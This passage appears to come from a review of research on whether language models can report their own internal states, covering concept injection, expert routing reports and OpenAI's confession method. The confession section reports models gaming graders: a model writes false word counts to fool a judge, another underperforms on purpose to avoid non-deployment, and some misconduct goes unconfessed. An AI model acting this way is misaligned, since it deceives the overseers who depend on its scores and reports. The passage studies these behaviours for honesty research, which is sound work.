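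The smallest model's accuracy on concepts absent from the training rose from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent, where random guessing would score 10 per cent. Two larger Llama models improved less, from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent and from 16.8 to 28.3 per cent. These figures are averages over many layers and injection strengths, including some at which the larger models were already perfect before training. The training worked best when Hahami and colleagues varied the layer. Using random noise instead of concepts raised the smallest model's accuracy to only 14.9 per cent.

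To test transfer, Hahami and colleagues injected a concept at two sentences and asked the model which injection was stronger. With the best version of the training, the smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, which they describe as generalization. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Always naming the first sentence would also score 50 per cent, because they tested each pair with the strengths both ways round. The initial score of 30.2 per cent therefore means that the model tended to pick the weaker injection, and on average the training did little more than remove this tendency. At the best combination of layer and strengths, however, its accuracy rose from 49.9 to 100 per cent. The larger models' averages stayed below 50 per cent when Hahami and colleagues varied the layer in training.

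### Which expert handled the word "cat"?

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report internal events that, unlike injected concepts, happen in every conversation. Proprioception is the sense that tells a person where their arm is with their eyes closed. Other people can check the arm's position by looking, but they can't check a feeling this way. Geiping requires a model's reports to be checkable too, so the state must exist whether or not the model reports it, and an observer with full access to the network must be able to verify it. The state must not be visible in the text, and for a report to be grounded, it must change when the state changes, even if the text stays the same.

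His main example comes from mixture-of-experts models. In many of their layers, a small component called a router sends each word or word fragment to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. One question was which expert layer 17's router had ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer isn't in the text, and in a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right one time in 256.

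Geiping took two precautions against shortcuts. Each training step changes the weights, which can change which expert the router picks. An answer recorded earlier may then not match the model's current activations, so the model could only learn to predict it from the text. He therefore took the correct answer from the same computation on which he was training the model. The router may also send a word such as "cat" to the same expert most of the time, which would let the model memorize which expert goes with each word. To discourage this, he gave a tenth of the usual weight to examples where the most common answer for the word was correct.

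The models learned to name the top expert in ordinary conversation and to report which words they had considered likely at an earlier point. They did not learn to report what share of the routing weight the top expert had received. The ability carried over to conversations longer than those in training, and even to questions about the routing behind an earlier answer about routing. The models' general abilities barely declined.

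### Rewarding a confession

All these methods need a measured answer to train on, which developers often don't have for a model's conduct in real tasks. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that works without one. After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a confession that listed the instructions the answer should have followed, judged whether it had followed each one, and noted any doubts. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty. This score never affected the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated could keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another by admitting it.

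In one test, the model had to write a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to trick the grader, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

The reward model can be wrong about whether the main answer followed the instructions, so a model could try to deceive it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of passing the tests by a trick, so it gets more reward on average by using the trick. If a false denial would also fool the reward model 50 per cent of the time, but the reward model would accept an honest confession 90 per cent of the time, the model does better to confess. A confession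 is easy to support because the model can point to the trick in its own answer.

OpenAI ran an experiment that supports this, using the same weak judge, which was bad at counting, for both the letters and the confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the judge about the letters more often, but it also learned to confess in nearly 100 per cent of cases where it had broken the rules.

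Averaged across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, not just of cases where the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed 22 per cent of its misconduct.

According to OpenAI, most of the missed cases happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realized its mistake. This is the method's main limit as a source of self-knowledge. If a model misreads code because of the names in it, as Gemma did with "max" and "min", it may well misread the code again in its confession and report that everything is correct. Training rewards the account that the judge finds most convincing, and a judge that shares the misunderstanding won't correct it. A report of no violations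 can also be as hard to check as the original work.

Confessions are also better suited to reporting what a model did than why. In some tests, researchers told the model it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent, to see whether it would fail on purpose. After newer training, it did worse at confessing in these tests. Barak and colleagues found that it often admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. They regard most of these cases as borderline. In other tests, a monitoring model had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, and in many of them it did worse when it read the confession than when it read the chain of thought. A confession goes through a list of requirements, so it may omit an influence that none of them covers.

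When a model writes a confession, it can still draw on activations from its earlier work, which might contain information that the text does not. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested whether this helps. They could do so by comparing the accuracy of the model's confessions about its own answers with the accuracy of confessions it writes for another model's answers. If the two were equally accurate, the model would only be checking finished work, as any outsider could.

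### A detector for one task

Singh and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their tests because training may give a model a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity. This concern applies particularly to injected concepts. Ferrara (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that a fine-tuned model detected interventions almost perfectly, even for activation patterns absent from its training, while open models without the fine-tuning failed. But detecting new patterns is still the same kind of task, so the result doesn't show that the model can report other aspects of its processing.

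To tell the difference, researchers need to test the trained model on another kind of state and compare its score with chance and with the score of an outsider trained on the same examples. By this standard, the smallest Llama's 52.2 per cent is a weak result. Zeng and colleagues' uneven gains are more promising as evidence of transfer, but not of self-access. The test questions also have to be hard to answer with a simple rule. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, gives the example of "Paris is the capital of", where anyone can see that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the".

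Another useful control for Hahami's models would adapt Singh and colleagues' misleading text about sushi. One of the ten sentences could be oddly worded while a different one contained the injected concept. A model that detected oddities in general would often pick the oddly worded sentence.

Even if the training transferred broadly, Perez and Long's plan would have a gap. Geiping points out that an observer can verify the answers to most of their training questions, but not to the questions they ultimately want to ask, which are about feelings and desires. A model might learn to report every internal event that researchers can measure and still answer questions about feelings and desires by imitating people.

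### Reciting or monitoring?

While learning to choose flats as Macbeth, GPT-4o may also have stored a description of what Macbeth likes, which it could later repeat without consulting the process by which it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues ruled out common sense and earlier choices as sources of the reports, but their design can't rule out a stored description. Researchers could test whether the reports are grounded in the choice process, as in concept injection, by shifting the activations so that noise matters less to the choice. Only a report based on monitoring would then change.

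*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes such a test for reports of internal signals, such as how active a neuron is. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's reports followed naturally occurring signals well, but in most cases followed signals poorly when the researchers had set their values. The model had apparently learned to infer the usual value from other information instead of using the signal itself. When the researchers included altered signals in the training, the reports followed them much better and remained accurate for natural ones.

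Geiping found a natural version of this control. When two experts are almost tied, tiny rounding differences can change which one the router picks for the same text, depending on whether the computer is processing one conversation or several at once. His trained model usually named one of the two experts, but it picked the right one no more often than chance. The difference may simply have been too small for the model to detect. When he deliberately changed the routing by larger amounts, reports from models that had completed both stages of training stayed well above chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a random one. The reports therefore depend at least partly on the actual routing, but they do not reflect every detail of it.

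### When the behaviour moves towards the report

Training can make a model's report match its behaviour by changing either the report or the behaviour. Suppose a medical model tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user suggests, and a developer trains it to say that it relies only on symptoms. The training might also cause the model to do so. The statement would then be true, but it would not describe the model the developer set out to examine.

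Li, who also led the work on explaining computations, considers this effect potentially useful because it could make models more predictable and easier to correct. *Self-CTRL* (2026) produces it deliberately by training a model's behaviour to match its explanations. An observer who had not seen the explanations could predict the original model's behaviour with 73.0 per cent accuracy. That accuracy was 73.2 per cent after training that changed only the explanations, and 78.5 per cent after training that changed the behaviour. The model had become easier to predict in general, so its explanations had less room to improve the predictions.

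Researchers can detect such a shift by keeping a copy of the original model, giving both versions the same questions, and comparing the trained model's reports with how each version behaves. If the reports fit the trained model but not the original, the behaviour has changed. Since any training can change behaviour, they also need a version trained for the same amount on something else. In the work on explaining computations, Li's team took the correct answers from a fixed copy of the model, which kept them stable, but strictly speaking the trained model was then describing an earlier version of itself.

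This matters more in some cases than in others. Zeng and colleagues found no significant difference in results when they remeasured their models' behaviour during training, presumably because the training changed it little. In Geiping's experiments, the correct answers to most kinds of question changed considerably, and his models mostly gave the new answers. In *Introspective Coupling*, models' explanations also changed to match their behaviour when other training altered it, even though the example explanations still described the old behaviour. This is useful to a developer who wants to know how the finished model behaves, but anyone investigating what the original model did would have to examine a saved copy of it.
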